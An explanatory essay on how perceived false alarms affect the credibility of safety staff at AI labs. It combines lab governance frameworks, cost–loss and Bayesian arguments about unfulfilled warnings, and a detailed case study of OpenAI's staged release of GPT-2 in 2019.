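# How perceived false alarms affect the credibility of safety staff inside AI labs

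## What counts as a false alarm inside an AI lab?

Safety staff at AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, work to find, measure or reduce the risks of those models. Some test whether a new model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Others write the rules for users, watch what people do with a model after its release, or study how to make models follow human intentions. Part of the job is to argue that the company should delay a release, add protections or stop a training run. Sometimes the company releases the model anyway, or releases it later, and nobody sees any harm. An early case came in 2019, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its language model GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse.

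The cry wolf effect, named after the fable, is a fall in people's willingness to heed warnings after earlier warnings came to nothing. People may then ignore a warning when the danger is real. It is hard to establish whether this happens inside AI labs, because labs publish little about their internal arguments and people use "false alarm" to mean several different things.

### How a concern reaches the people who decide

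A lab makes several decisions about a model, and a warning can concern any of them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, separates research, internal deployment (use by the company's staff) and external deployment (use by everyone else).

The people who might raise a concern work in different teams, and the boundaries between those teams shift. OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that set usage policies, monitor models in use, act against abuse and pass what they learn to "upstream" safety teams. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had handed parts of the work on catastrophic risk to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed those risks, and told The Next Web that its research leaders in the field all report to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic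 model risks*, 2026).

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for severe risks, sets out the formal process for releases. Staff first run automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a preset score that may mean the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee drawn from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how harm could occur, which protections guard against it and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, more testing of the protections, or different conditions. It commits to keeping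 its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as possible.

The group makes recommendations, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership chooses the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision. The committee, along with the full board, can also delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns.

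Concerns also arise after release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) lists employee escalation, automated monitoring, user complaints and the press among the ways a safety incident can come to light. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which journalists find that a political group is using a company's model to run a destabilisation campaign. The security team's manager takes the matter to the chief information security officer, and the company cuts the number of prompts that most customers can send per hour.

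Training is where safety staff have gained the most formal power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to a critical level of hacking ability. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that no frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) should continue without structured safety documentation. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the guidelines call for a colleague to write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety argument. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then read the argument, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting this into practice. The head of safety therefore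 has more than an advisory role, but an analyst who finds a problem still has to persuade someone with a veto.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a different approach. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company writes periodic Risk Reports, with provision for outside review. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review that takes place before the company's own staff begin to use a model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that if the company decides to proceed partly because its model adds little to existing risk, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trustees the power to ask for an external review. These arrangements bring a concern to people outside management but do not give the employee who raised it a vote.

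An adviser without a vote can affect a decision only by changing what the decision-maker believes. Precautions are expensive, and the expense is visible at once. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. O'Brien and colleagues list further reasons for a company to hesitate before it restricts a model, including damage to its reputation, legal exposure and the fear that less careful competitors will overtake it. The harm that precautions are meant to prevent has not happened yet, so an executive has to rely largely on the safety staff's tests and judgement to estimate its size and likelihood. Published rules document who decides. How much weight executives give to the advice has to be inferred, but it very likely depends on what they think of the adviser.

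### Four outcomes, and two that are harder to see

Suppose safety staff consider whether a new model would let criminals break into hospital computers, and the company then releases the model as planned. Four outcomes are possible.

| | Criminals use the model to break in | No such break-in occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff warned** | Hit: the warning was right and the company went ahead regardless | False alarm: the company went ahead and hospitals came to no harm |
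| **Staff did not warn** | Miss: the harm took the company by surprise | Correct silence: there was nothing to warn about |

Strictly, a false alarm is a warning followed by no harm, even though the company took the action that staff had warned against or the feared event had a chance to occur. Without that second condition, every warning that prevented harm would count as a false alarm.

When someone acts on a warning and averts harm, an onlooker sees the same thing as in a false alarm, which is a warning followed by no harm. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept a significant number of computing jobs on pause until it could move them to more secure systems, because it had concluded that its Astra models might have a critical level of hacking ability. If those jobs never lead to an accident, the pause may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger of one. The two can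 sometimes be told apart, for instance if logs show attackers trying and failing to get past a new safeguard, or if a rival releases a similar model without the safeguard and harm follows, but often no such comparison is available.

Partial precautions make it even harder to tell whether a warning was a false alarm. The measures O'Brien and colleagues describe range from blocking individual users, to limiting how often anyone can query the model and filtering its outputs, to withdrawing the model entirely. A company that releases a model with filters has only partly heeded a warning against release. If no incidents occur over the following year, the filters may have prevented them, the model may have been harmless all along, or both may be partly true.

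Other warnings are still open. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development. Nobody can yet tell whether the concern behind that pause was justified. Releasing a model does not immediately settle such a concern either. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people find ways to get more out of a model long after its release, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A warning that "this model could help attackers" therefore stays open for as long as attackers can reach the model, unless the person who gave it named a date.

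Most warnings about AI models contain two claims, one about what the model can do and one about the harm that will result. Tests can settle the claim about ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reported that Astra, as the company had suspected, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, given the right tools and without a person guiding each step. Serious harm may still not follow if the stronger safeguards hold. Someone looking back could then call the warning an overreaction, although the staff were right about everything they had been able to test.

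A perceived false alarm is a warning that people later regard as mistaken, whether or not it was, and this later judgment is what matters for a person's reputation. Perceived false alarms include real false alarms, warnings about harms that were averted, unresolved warnings that onlookers have dismissed too early, and even correct warnings, if nobody traces the damage back to the model. A real false alarm that never went beyond a committee, however, may not harm its author's reputation, because hardly anyone knows about it.

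### The boy in the fable was lying

The boy who cried wolf knew there was no wolf. He made an unqualified claim about the present, which the villagers could check by walking up the hill. They were sensible to stop coming, because he had lied to them.

When a safety researcher reports a one-in-twenty chance that a release will lead to a serious attack, no attack will follow in most such cases, even if the estimate is exactly right. A quiet year therefore does not show that the researcher was wrong, let alone dishonest. People nonetheless use "crying wolf" for these warnings as well as for deliberate false alarms like the boy's, and so apply the fable's moral to cases it does not fit.

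Some warnings are precautions rather than predictions. OpenAI states in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that they had. Some models classed as dangerous under a rule like this will turn out not to be, even when the rule works as intended. A colleague who heard only that the safety team had classed such a model as dangerous may well remember the classification as a mistake.

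Some cases fall between the boy who cried wolf and the honest researcher. Suppose a researcher privately thinks the chance of an attack is one in twenty, but tells executives that an attack is likely because a small number would not persuade them. The researcher has misled them, however good the cause, and the fable fits fairly well if they trust the researcher less afterwards.

### What a warner can lose

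"Credibility" is too coarse a word here, because a person's standing in a company has at least three parts. The first is whether colleagues believe her when she says a risk is serious. The second is whether they trust her motives, or suspect that she exaggerates to win resources for her team or opposes the product whatever the tests show. The third is how much she influences decisions, which can be seen in whether she is included in the meetings where they are made and whether plans change after she speaks.

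Being thought sincere, being thought a good forecaster and having influence are separate things. An executive can believe that a researcher is sincere but a poor judge of probability. A head of safety with a veto can stop a training run even if every other reviewer doubts the forecast behind it. Safety staff can also lose influence for reasons unrelated to their record. The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team concerned who does the work and who reports to whom, and a reorganisation of that kind is not evidence that management had stopped believing the people it moved.

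Job titles are a poor guide to influence. An anonymous former OpenAI employee quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said that one colleague was, at a certain point, the only person with a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". This is one person's view, but it suggests that at least some insiders saw a gap between holding a safety post and having power. It does not show what caused the gap, and past false alarms are only one possible cause.

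### From one warning to the next

The fear about false alarms in AI labs is that safety staff will give a warning, no one will see any harm, and people will judge the warning to have been false. The staff who gave it would then lose standing, and when staff later warned about a stronger model, the people in charge would discount the warning.

A warning does not necessarily damage the credibility of the staff who gave it. If the harm occurs, their standing may rise. If it doesn't, colleagues may credit the precautions, recall that the warning described only a small chance of harm, or consider the question still open. They may also decide that the warning was wrong but reasonable given the evidence at the time, in which case nobody need lose credibility. Any loss may also be limited to one person or one kind of claim. For example, a team that overestimated the danger of machine-written propaganda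 might keep its full authority on computer security.

Lost credibility does not always weaken a later warning, because some warnings depend little on trust. If a sceptical engineer can reproduce a test result in an afternoon, they need little faith in the person who first reported it. Formal rules can also reduce the need for trust. Under the Preparedness Framework, once OpenAI determines that a model has reached the level it calls High, the model must have sufficient safeguards before release, regardless of how popular the safety team is. But someone still has to judge whether the model has reached that level and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

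An executive may also dismiss a warning for reasons unrelated to any earlier one, such as a competitor's upcoming launch, the cost of a delay, or thin evidence. Ignoring safety staff is therefore not enough to show a cry wolf effect. The evidence would have to connect the later decision to the earlier episode. For example, an executive might cite the old warning while rejecting the new one, or records might show that equally well-supported warnings drew less and less response after some of them had come to nothing.

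## How much credit should a warner lose when nothing happens?

A manager may be right to trust a safety researcher slightly less after she warns that a release could cause harm and none occurs. This is some evidence against her forecasting, and its strength depends on how likely she said the harm was. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand, and it gives a standard for judging whether people have overreacted to a false alarm. A related calculation shows when staff should warn.

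### When a warning is worth giving

Meteorologists often assess weather warnings with a cost–loss model. Call the cost of a precaution C, the loss it would prevent L, and the probability of the harm p. Someone who takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. Someone who does without it pays nothing if the harm stays away and L if it arrives, which averages out at p × L. The precaution is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C, or in other words when

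p > C/L.

The fraction C/L is the cost–loss ratio. If a precaution costs little and the loss would be large, the ratio is small, and a warning makes sense even if the harm probably won't occur.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out the ratio of cost to loss for the fable, treating the boy as an honest forecaster. Six villagers leave their work for an hour, at $10 an hour each, so a response costs $60. A wolf would kill perhaps three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The ratio is 0.1, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he were only just over 10% sure each time, about 90% of his alarms would be false, even if he judged the odds perfectly. That is an upper limit, because he would sometimes be surer. If his estimates ranged evenly from 0 to 100%, those above 10% would average 55%, and 45% of his alarms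 would be false. The villagers stopped responding at a false alarm ratio (the share of warnings that come to nothing) of around 67%, which suggests to Roulston and Smith that the villagers had never weighed the costs against the benefits.

The same calculation applies to a model release, as these invented figures show. Delaying a new model for a month to build a filter would cost a lab $20 million in lost sales, and the filter would prevent a cyberattack that would otherwise do $1 billion of damage. The cost–loss ratio is 0.02, so the delay pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 2%. Safety staff put the chance at 5%. If they are right, releasing immediately would cost $50 million on average, two and a half times as much as waiting, even though there would be no attack in 19 cases out of 20.

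Over twenty releases like this one, the lab would spend $400 million on delays and prevent, on average, one attack costing $1 billion. But there is a 36% chance that none of the twenty models would have led to an attack, in which case the lab would have spent the money without preventing anything, even though the advice was good.

An imperfect filter raises the threshold. If it stopped only half of all attacks, the delay would be worthwhile above 4%. If it stopped only a quarter, the threshold would be 8%, and the staff's 5% would no longer justify waiting. The rule also assumes that people respond to the twentieth warning as readily as to the first. Roulston and Smith go on to model a public whose compliance falls as false alarms accumulate.

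### What a quiet release tells a listener

Roulston and Smith dislike the usual phrase "false alarm rate" because it encourages people to think they can judge a single probability forecast by its outcome. An outcome can still shift a listener's confidence a little, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, gives the size of the shift.

Suppose a researcher sees a 5% chance that a release will lead to a serious attack, while a sceptical colleague puts it at 0.1%. An executive is unsure which of them to believe. The lab releases the model unchanged and no attack follows. The researcher had given that outcome a 95% chance and the sceptic 99.9%, so the executive should revise the odds as follows:

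odds for the researcher afterwards = odds before × 0.95/0.999.

One quiet release multiplies the odds that the researcher is right by about 0.95, so an executive who began with 50% confidence in the researcher should now have just under 49%. Ten independent quiet releases multiply the odds by about 0.60, which lowers that confidence to 38%. A single attack would multiply the odds by 50 (0.05 divided by 0.001), enough to outweigh 77 quiet releases.

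If the researcher had said 90%, one quiet release would multiply the odds that she is right by 0.1/0.999, cutting them tenfold. The executive's confidence in her should then fall from 50% to 9%. If she had said 5% each time, it would take 46 quiet releases in a row to lower confidence in her that far. So the higher the probability a warner gives, the more credit she should lose each time nothing happens.

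The essayist Scott Alexander reaches the same conclusion in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (2024). He invents a pundit, Penny Panic, who predicts at every election that a Republican victory will end American democracy. A listener who thought the danger was close to zero, but gave Penny's figure of 90% equal weight, would start at 45%. After three Republican terms that democracy survives, that estimate should fall to 0.09%. If the dispute were between 2% and almost nothing, the same three terms would leave the listener still almost evenly split between the two.

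These calculations hold only if nothing was done to prevent the feared event. Suppose the lab had added a safeguard that stops four attacks out of five. The researcher's 5% forecast then implies only a 1% chance of a successful attack, and a release without one should lower her odds by about 1%. A colleague who had said 90% would lose 18% of his odds instead of 90%. So an executive has to know how well the safeguard works before judging the person who asked for it, and the best evidence of how well it works may come from the same safety team.

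The figure for ten releases also assumes that the researcher made a new 5% estimate before each release, knowing how the earlier ones had gone. If she made all ten estimates at the start, they might all depend on the same unknown, such as whether any criminal group wants this sort of help. Ten releases without incident could then provide little more evidence than one.

### When each model is more dangerous than the last

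Suppose a researcher is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events she gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. She estimates the chance that each of five successive models will cause serious harm, and the lab releases all of them on schedule. Because she expects models to grow more capable, her estimates are not all the same.

| Model | Her estimate for this model | Chance of no harm from any model so far |
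|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 99% |
| Second | 2% | 97% |
| Third | 5% | 92% |
| Fourth | 10% | 83% |
| Fifth | 30% | 58% |

The chance that none of the first four models causes harm is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 83%. Her record will therefore probably look worst just before her most serious warning, about the fifth model, because she will have no harm to point to even though all four estimates were right. The fifth model will probably cause no harm either.

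If the rival view is again a 0.1% chance of harm for every model, the four quiet releases multiply the odds that her 30% forecast is right by about 0.83. An executive who started at even odds should now be 45% confident in her. Weighting the two forecasts by that confidence puts the chance of harm from the fifth model at about 14%, far above the 2% that justified a month's delay in the earlier example. An executive who initially gave her a one in ten chance of being right would arrive at 2.6%, and should still delay.

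Alexander tells a medical version of this story. A doctor advises a patient against taking 100 mg of an experimental drug because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander was partly answering people who said that safety advocates had been wrong to worry about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations, and then 10²⁴, so nobody needed to listen to them about 10²⁵.

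The comparison works only if danger rises with each step. Every drug is toxic at some dose. Alexander thinks it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous, but that is part of what his opponents dispute, and releases without incident should count as some evidence for their view.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 90% chance that one of the next ten models will be dangerous and a 10% chance that none will be, but has no idea which one it would be. The first model then has a 9% chance of being dangerous. After five harmless models, the observer should be only 82% sure that any of the ten is dangerous, but the chance that the next model is dangerous has risen to 16%. After nine harmless models, both figures are 47%. A sceptic who says that the record has weakened the case for danger and a researcher who says that the next model is the riskiest yet can therefore both be right.

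Repeating a warning does not show that the danger is growing. Alexander sees no reason why dictatorship should become more likely with each election, so Penny cannot claim that she is getting closer to some threshold. For AI models, tests can help to show whether the danger is growing. OpenAI's finding that Astra could discover and exploit unknown security flaws is a reason to worry about hacking, regardless of whether earlier warnings came true.

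### The case for tolerating false alarms

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, thinks that people punish unfulfilled warnings far too heavily. Using the fable of the boy who cried wolf, she argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than responding to an alarm, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth it to stop one attack. When people asked her whether anyone in AI safety had cried wolf about an earlier GPT model, her instinct was to assure them that she knew of no such warning. She later decided that this answer was harmful, because giving it meant accepting that even one unfulfilled warning would be an embarrassment. People who believe they have only one chance to raise the alarm will save it for a danger that nobody can deny.

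Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) found that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks. Participants expected that if nothing happened, others would think them alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. These findings are about what warners expect, so they leave open how much standing safety staff in a lab actually lose.

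Grace concedes that people who warn only of unlikely events can always say, when nothing happens, that they never called the event likely. To hold such people accountable, she proposes collecting long records of the predictions a person or movement has made and scoring them.

Kat Woods makes a similar case in *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* (2022). Her boy shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers come running, find nothing, and conclude that his probabilities are wrong. Only some come the second time. None come the third time, and a wolf eats them all. Woods compares the villagers to people who saw the SARS and H1N1 outbreaks fall short of the worst fears and decided that pandemic experts were alarmists, before COVID-19 arrived.

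By Bayes' rule, two quiet alarms gave the villagers very little reason to ignore the third. They should have lowered the odds that the boy's 5% estimate was right, rather than a rival estimate of 0.1%, by only about 10%. The villagers were also unlucky, since at least one wolf comes only about 14% of the time when there are three 5% warnings. But the story assumes that the boy is reliable. Real villagers would not know where his 5% came from, and they could not have judged from two quiet alarms whether it was sound.

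In an earlier version of the parable, the boy's estimate of the chance of a wolf rose with each alarm, which is closer to the situation of a lab whose models are growing more capable. A reader objected that this might teach people to worry only once the estimate was high, so Woods changed it to 5% for every alarm.

### Warners and listeners pay different costs

Grace's example of ninety-nine false alarms relies on everyone in the village sharing the same costs and losses, which may not be true in a company. In the invented release, most of the $1 billion in damage might fall on hospitals, banks and their customers, while the lab might lose $100 million through lawsuits and cancelled contracts. Since the delay costs the lab $20 million, the threshold for delaying rises from 2% to 20% if only the lab's losses are counted.

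A researcher who cares about the hospitals will then warn at 5%, and an executive who looks only at the company's accounts will reject her warning despite believing it. To an outsider, this looks the same as lost credibility. The executive might also stop reading warnings because none has exceeded 20%, and then miss one that does.

This objection limits Grace's argument without refuting it. How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on whose losses count, which is a dispute about values or law that a forecasting record can't settle. Roulston and Smith offer a partial answer. A forecaster who issues a warning without a probability assumes something about the listener's cost–loss ratio, whereas one who gives a probability leaves that judgement to the listener. A board member and an executive can then apply different thresholds to the same 5% probability. Their interests still conflict,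 but they need not mistake that conflict for a disagreement about the facts.

### Warnings without numbers

Bayes' rule requires a probability, and many warnings don't include one. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, said that AI's own developers think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that "could" describes a possible outcome, while a forecast needs a clearly defined event and stated assumptions. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% could use Coxon's words, and so could someone who thinks it is 90%. If 2030 arrives safely, one listener may therefore take no credit from Coxon and another nearly all of it, without either making an arithmetic error.

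A reader of Woods's parable raised a related problem with a boy who shouts "wolf" whenever he thinks the chance of one is above 5%. He is like an oversensitive car alarm, which people sensibly learn to ignore. His shout is the same at 6% as at 95%, so the villagers can't tell from it when to run. If he stated the chance instead, they could weigh it.

A warning that includes a probability may still not get a fair hearing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years without proper safeguards, and said that current risks were low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). A month later, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones grouped this forecast with years of earlier alarms about lost jobs and loss of control, and wrote of the earlier alarms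 that "none of that has come to pass."

Even if the risk were the same in every month of the decade, one quiet month would reduce the odds of Hubinger's forecast, relative to the view that there is no risk, by about 0.1%. Since he thinks the risk is low now, it should reduce them by less. Jones also complains that the forecasters gave no evidence for their figures. That is a better argument, and the forecasters can't answer it by waiting.

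Forecasts of extinction are also hard to score because nobody would be left to record a correct one, so a forecaster's record can contain only years when it didn't happen. Listeners can instead check her predictions about events that should happen sooner and more often if her reasoning is right. For example, if she expects a model to help criminals break into hospitals, she should also expect criminals to try using it that way, and the lab could check its logs for attempts. If she won't make even predictions like these, her record deserves neither credit nor blame, and listeners can judge only her arguments.

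### How many alarms a small probability can excuse

A researcher could claim a 5% chance of an attack because that is high enough to force a delay and too low for anyone to show that she exaggerated. Suppose the true chance is 1%. In the invented release, a month's delay would then cost $20 million to avoid an average loss of only $10 million. An executive who started with even odds between the two estimates would need to see 73 releases in a row without an attack, or about eighteen years at four major releases a year, before favouring the 1% estimate by 20 to 1.

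Estimating a 5% risk of disaster per release does not excuse a warner for an unlimited number of false alarms. If the estimate were right, there would be less than a 5% chance of 59 releases in a row passing without a disaster. But no lab can wait for 59 releases. This is a serious problem for Grace's proposal if the record contains only warnings of disaster, because whether a delay is worthwhile can depend on whether the risk is 1% or 5%, and the lab has to decide long before the record can show which estimate was better.

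A lab can learn about the same researcher's judgement sooner by asking her about more frequent events, such as whether outside testers will get past a new filter within a week. If she keeps saying 60% and they succeed 20% of the time, about nine such questions will typically bring the odds to 20 to 1 against her estimate. Keeping these scores takes some organisation, and skill at predicting broken filters may not carry over to predicting catastrophes. The scores are still better evidence about her judgement than a few quiet years.

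An executive can also ask where the 5% came from. Davila Montenegro wants forecasters to state their assumptions and say what evidence would make them revise their estimate. A researcher might reply that the model broke into three of ten test networks, that she knows of two criminal groups with the means to use it, and that she would lower her estimate to 1% if the model failed on a harder set of networks. The lab can run that test before the release, without waiting to see whether anyone attacks a hospital.

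## Was the staged release of GPT-2 a false alarm?

OpenAI gave no probability of harm when it warned about GPT-2 in February 2019, so we can't use Bayes' rule to calculate how much credibility its staff should have lost when no harm appeared. But documents and interviews show what the staff feared, how sure they were, and what they learned over the next nine months.

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word by training on text from eight million web pages, and it could continue a user's opening lines for several paragraphs. Its largest version has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), over ten times as many as its predecessor.

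### What OpenAI said it feared

*Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, lists four misuses that staff could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. OpenAI released a small version of the model and withheld the larger ones, the training code and the data.

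OpenAI called the decision to stage the release an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build the same model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time for discussion. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of large AI models, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

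*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI decided to stage the release. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. OpenAI's staff played with GPT-2 during 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people urging him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. That winter Cameron generated fake news about Brexit and shared samples with colleagues, which alarmed them further. In January 2019 Google researchers named long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a similar model, and OpenAI's staff decided to make their concerns public first.

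Fear of misuse was only part of the motive. Cameron told Shevlane that withholding the model was also "a symbolic thing". He expected careful publication to matter a great deal within five years, and thought the field should start practising while the idea still seemed like a joke. OpenAI didn't hide this motive, since its announcement discussed the need for new publication norms. But it makes the episode harder to judge, because a precaution taken partly as practice isn't a false alarm just because the feared harm doesn't occur. Still, OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding this particular model, and critics were entitled to judge the decision on that basis.

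### "Too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" became attached to GPT-2, but it doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, mentioned a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The hosts of the podcast Practical AI attributed the phrase to a Wired article in *Episode #32*.

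OpenAI said it was worried about GPT-2 and wanted time. Anyone who remembers the warning as "too dangerous to release", a stronger claim with no doubt and no end date, will take the full release in November as a retraction.

OpenAI was partly responsible for the confusion. It briefed journalists before the announcement, and in February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It didn't describe a staged release until May, and MIT Technology Review reported this as a change of stance. A reader who had followed the coverage could reasonably conclude that the company had backed down.

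Many researchers were hostile from the first day. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, written for the research group fast.ai, Howard (2019) summarised the academic complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. One researcher quoted by Shevlane mocked the idea that a gain of 0.8 points on a standard test had made a language model dangerous. Others resented that reporters had tried GPT-2 before scientists could. Some onlookers suspected a financial motive, because OpenAI was raising capital and moving away from non-profit status.

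Shevlane explains why a lab finds this charge hard to escape. A lab that says its model has a new and dangerous ability is also claiming a breakthrough, and researchers who compete for scientific credit notice that claim as much as the warning.

Critics questioned the motives and competence of OpenAI's staff in February, before anyone could know whether harm would follow. Any credibility the staff lost that week was therefore due to their giving the warning and how they gave it. They may have lost more later, when the harm didn't appear, but the early hostility makes that effect difficult to isolate. Researchers did worry that false alarms in general would damage their credibility. Shevlane quotes one who wrote in 2020 that if scientists invoked human-level AI after every breakthrough, "people will just stop taking us seriously", but that remark wasn't about GPT-2.

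Howard was more sympathetic than the academics he described. He estimated that copying the model would cost about $100,000 and take another organisation at least a couple of months. This delay would give people time to prepare, much as security researchers warn of a software flaw before publishing the details. But a foreign government could easily find $100,000 for a disinformation campaign, while the sum would be too much for small organisations that might build defences. Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

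The Gradient also published a defence, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which responded to the argument that society had coped with earlier tools for fakery such as Photoshop. It said that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

### Four versions in nine months

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes. (Its early documents give slightly lower counts for the first three.)

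| 2019 | Largest version OpenAI had published | What other groups did around then |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Some began work on copies |
| May | 355 million | A Seattle team described Grover, a similar model for writing fake news, and kept its largest version back |
| August | 774 million | Two students put a full-size copy online |
| November | 1.5 billion | Salesforce had already published a slightly larger model in September |

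In May, OpenAI's staff argued that many groups could already train a model like the second version, and that it carried much less risk than the full model. They also began giving the larger versions to selected outside researchers.

When OpenAI released the third version in August, it reported having four such partners. Researchers at Cornell University had tested whether people believed the model's news stories. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. The University of Oregon was looking for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying how to detect the model's text after further training.

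The fourth partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material. OpenAI reported in November that these versions could produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed how an extremist group could use the model, but was not evidence that any group had.

Detecting GPT-2's text turned out to be difficult. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, staff had estimated that a detector in everyday use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

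The tests supported much of what OpenAI had said about GPT-2's abilities. It could write convincingly, people could adapt it for propaganda, and software couldn't reliably detect its output. There was less support for the prediction of harm. By November, OpenAI staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found "no strong evidence of misuse", though they said they couldn't be aware of every threat.

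OpenAI gave several reasons for publishing the full model in November. It scored 6.91 on Cornell's ten-point credibility scale, barely more than the 6.72 of the version already public. Publishing it would also help people working on detection. Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule so that the field would have one complete staged release to learn from. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Withholding the model had become less useful, so the release was not simply an admission that the fear had been groundless.

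### The people who copied it

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that it took four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar to the full model. The delay lasted that long mainly because several groups that could have released a similar model chose not to. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

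The Grover team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built its model in only about two months. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, thought OpenAI had the risk backwards. He told Shevlane that if researchers couldn't study such models, they would have no defence when an adversary built one. His team had wanted to work on GPT-2 but found OpenAI's terms too restrictive. He still held back the largest Grover model until September, partly to avoid upsetting colleagues who thought it dangerous. In the meantime, he sent it to researchers who asked by email.

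Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, talked him through the possible misuses. Leahy took them more seriously afterwards but still meant to publish. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make superintelligent AI safe. The researcher didn't think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, but he argued that before far more powerful systems arrived, labs needed to get into the habit of taking their time. Leahy agreed at once and did not release his model, which later proved much weaker than the original.

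The argument that persuaded Leahy would have held even if GPT-2 were harmless. So at least one supporter of the delay had never expected the harm, though people later criticized the delay because that harm didn't occur.

In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put a copy online that performed almost as well as the full GPT-2. They too had first wanted to study the original but couldn't get it. They used $500,000 worth of computing power, which Google supplied free, as it had for Leahy. Gokaslan said Google wanted to show how well its chips ran large models. He also said that most of the computing power was wasted and that a patient person could do the job for under $10,000.

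Salesforce followed in September with CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to wrongdoers, but CTRL let users ask for text in the style of a particular online forum, including one devoted to conspiracy theories.

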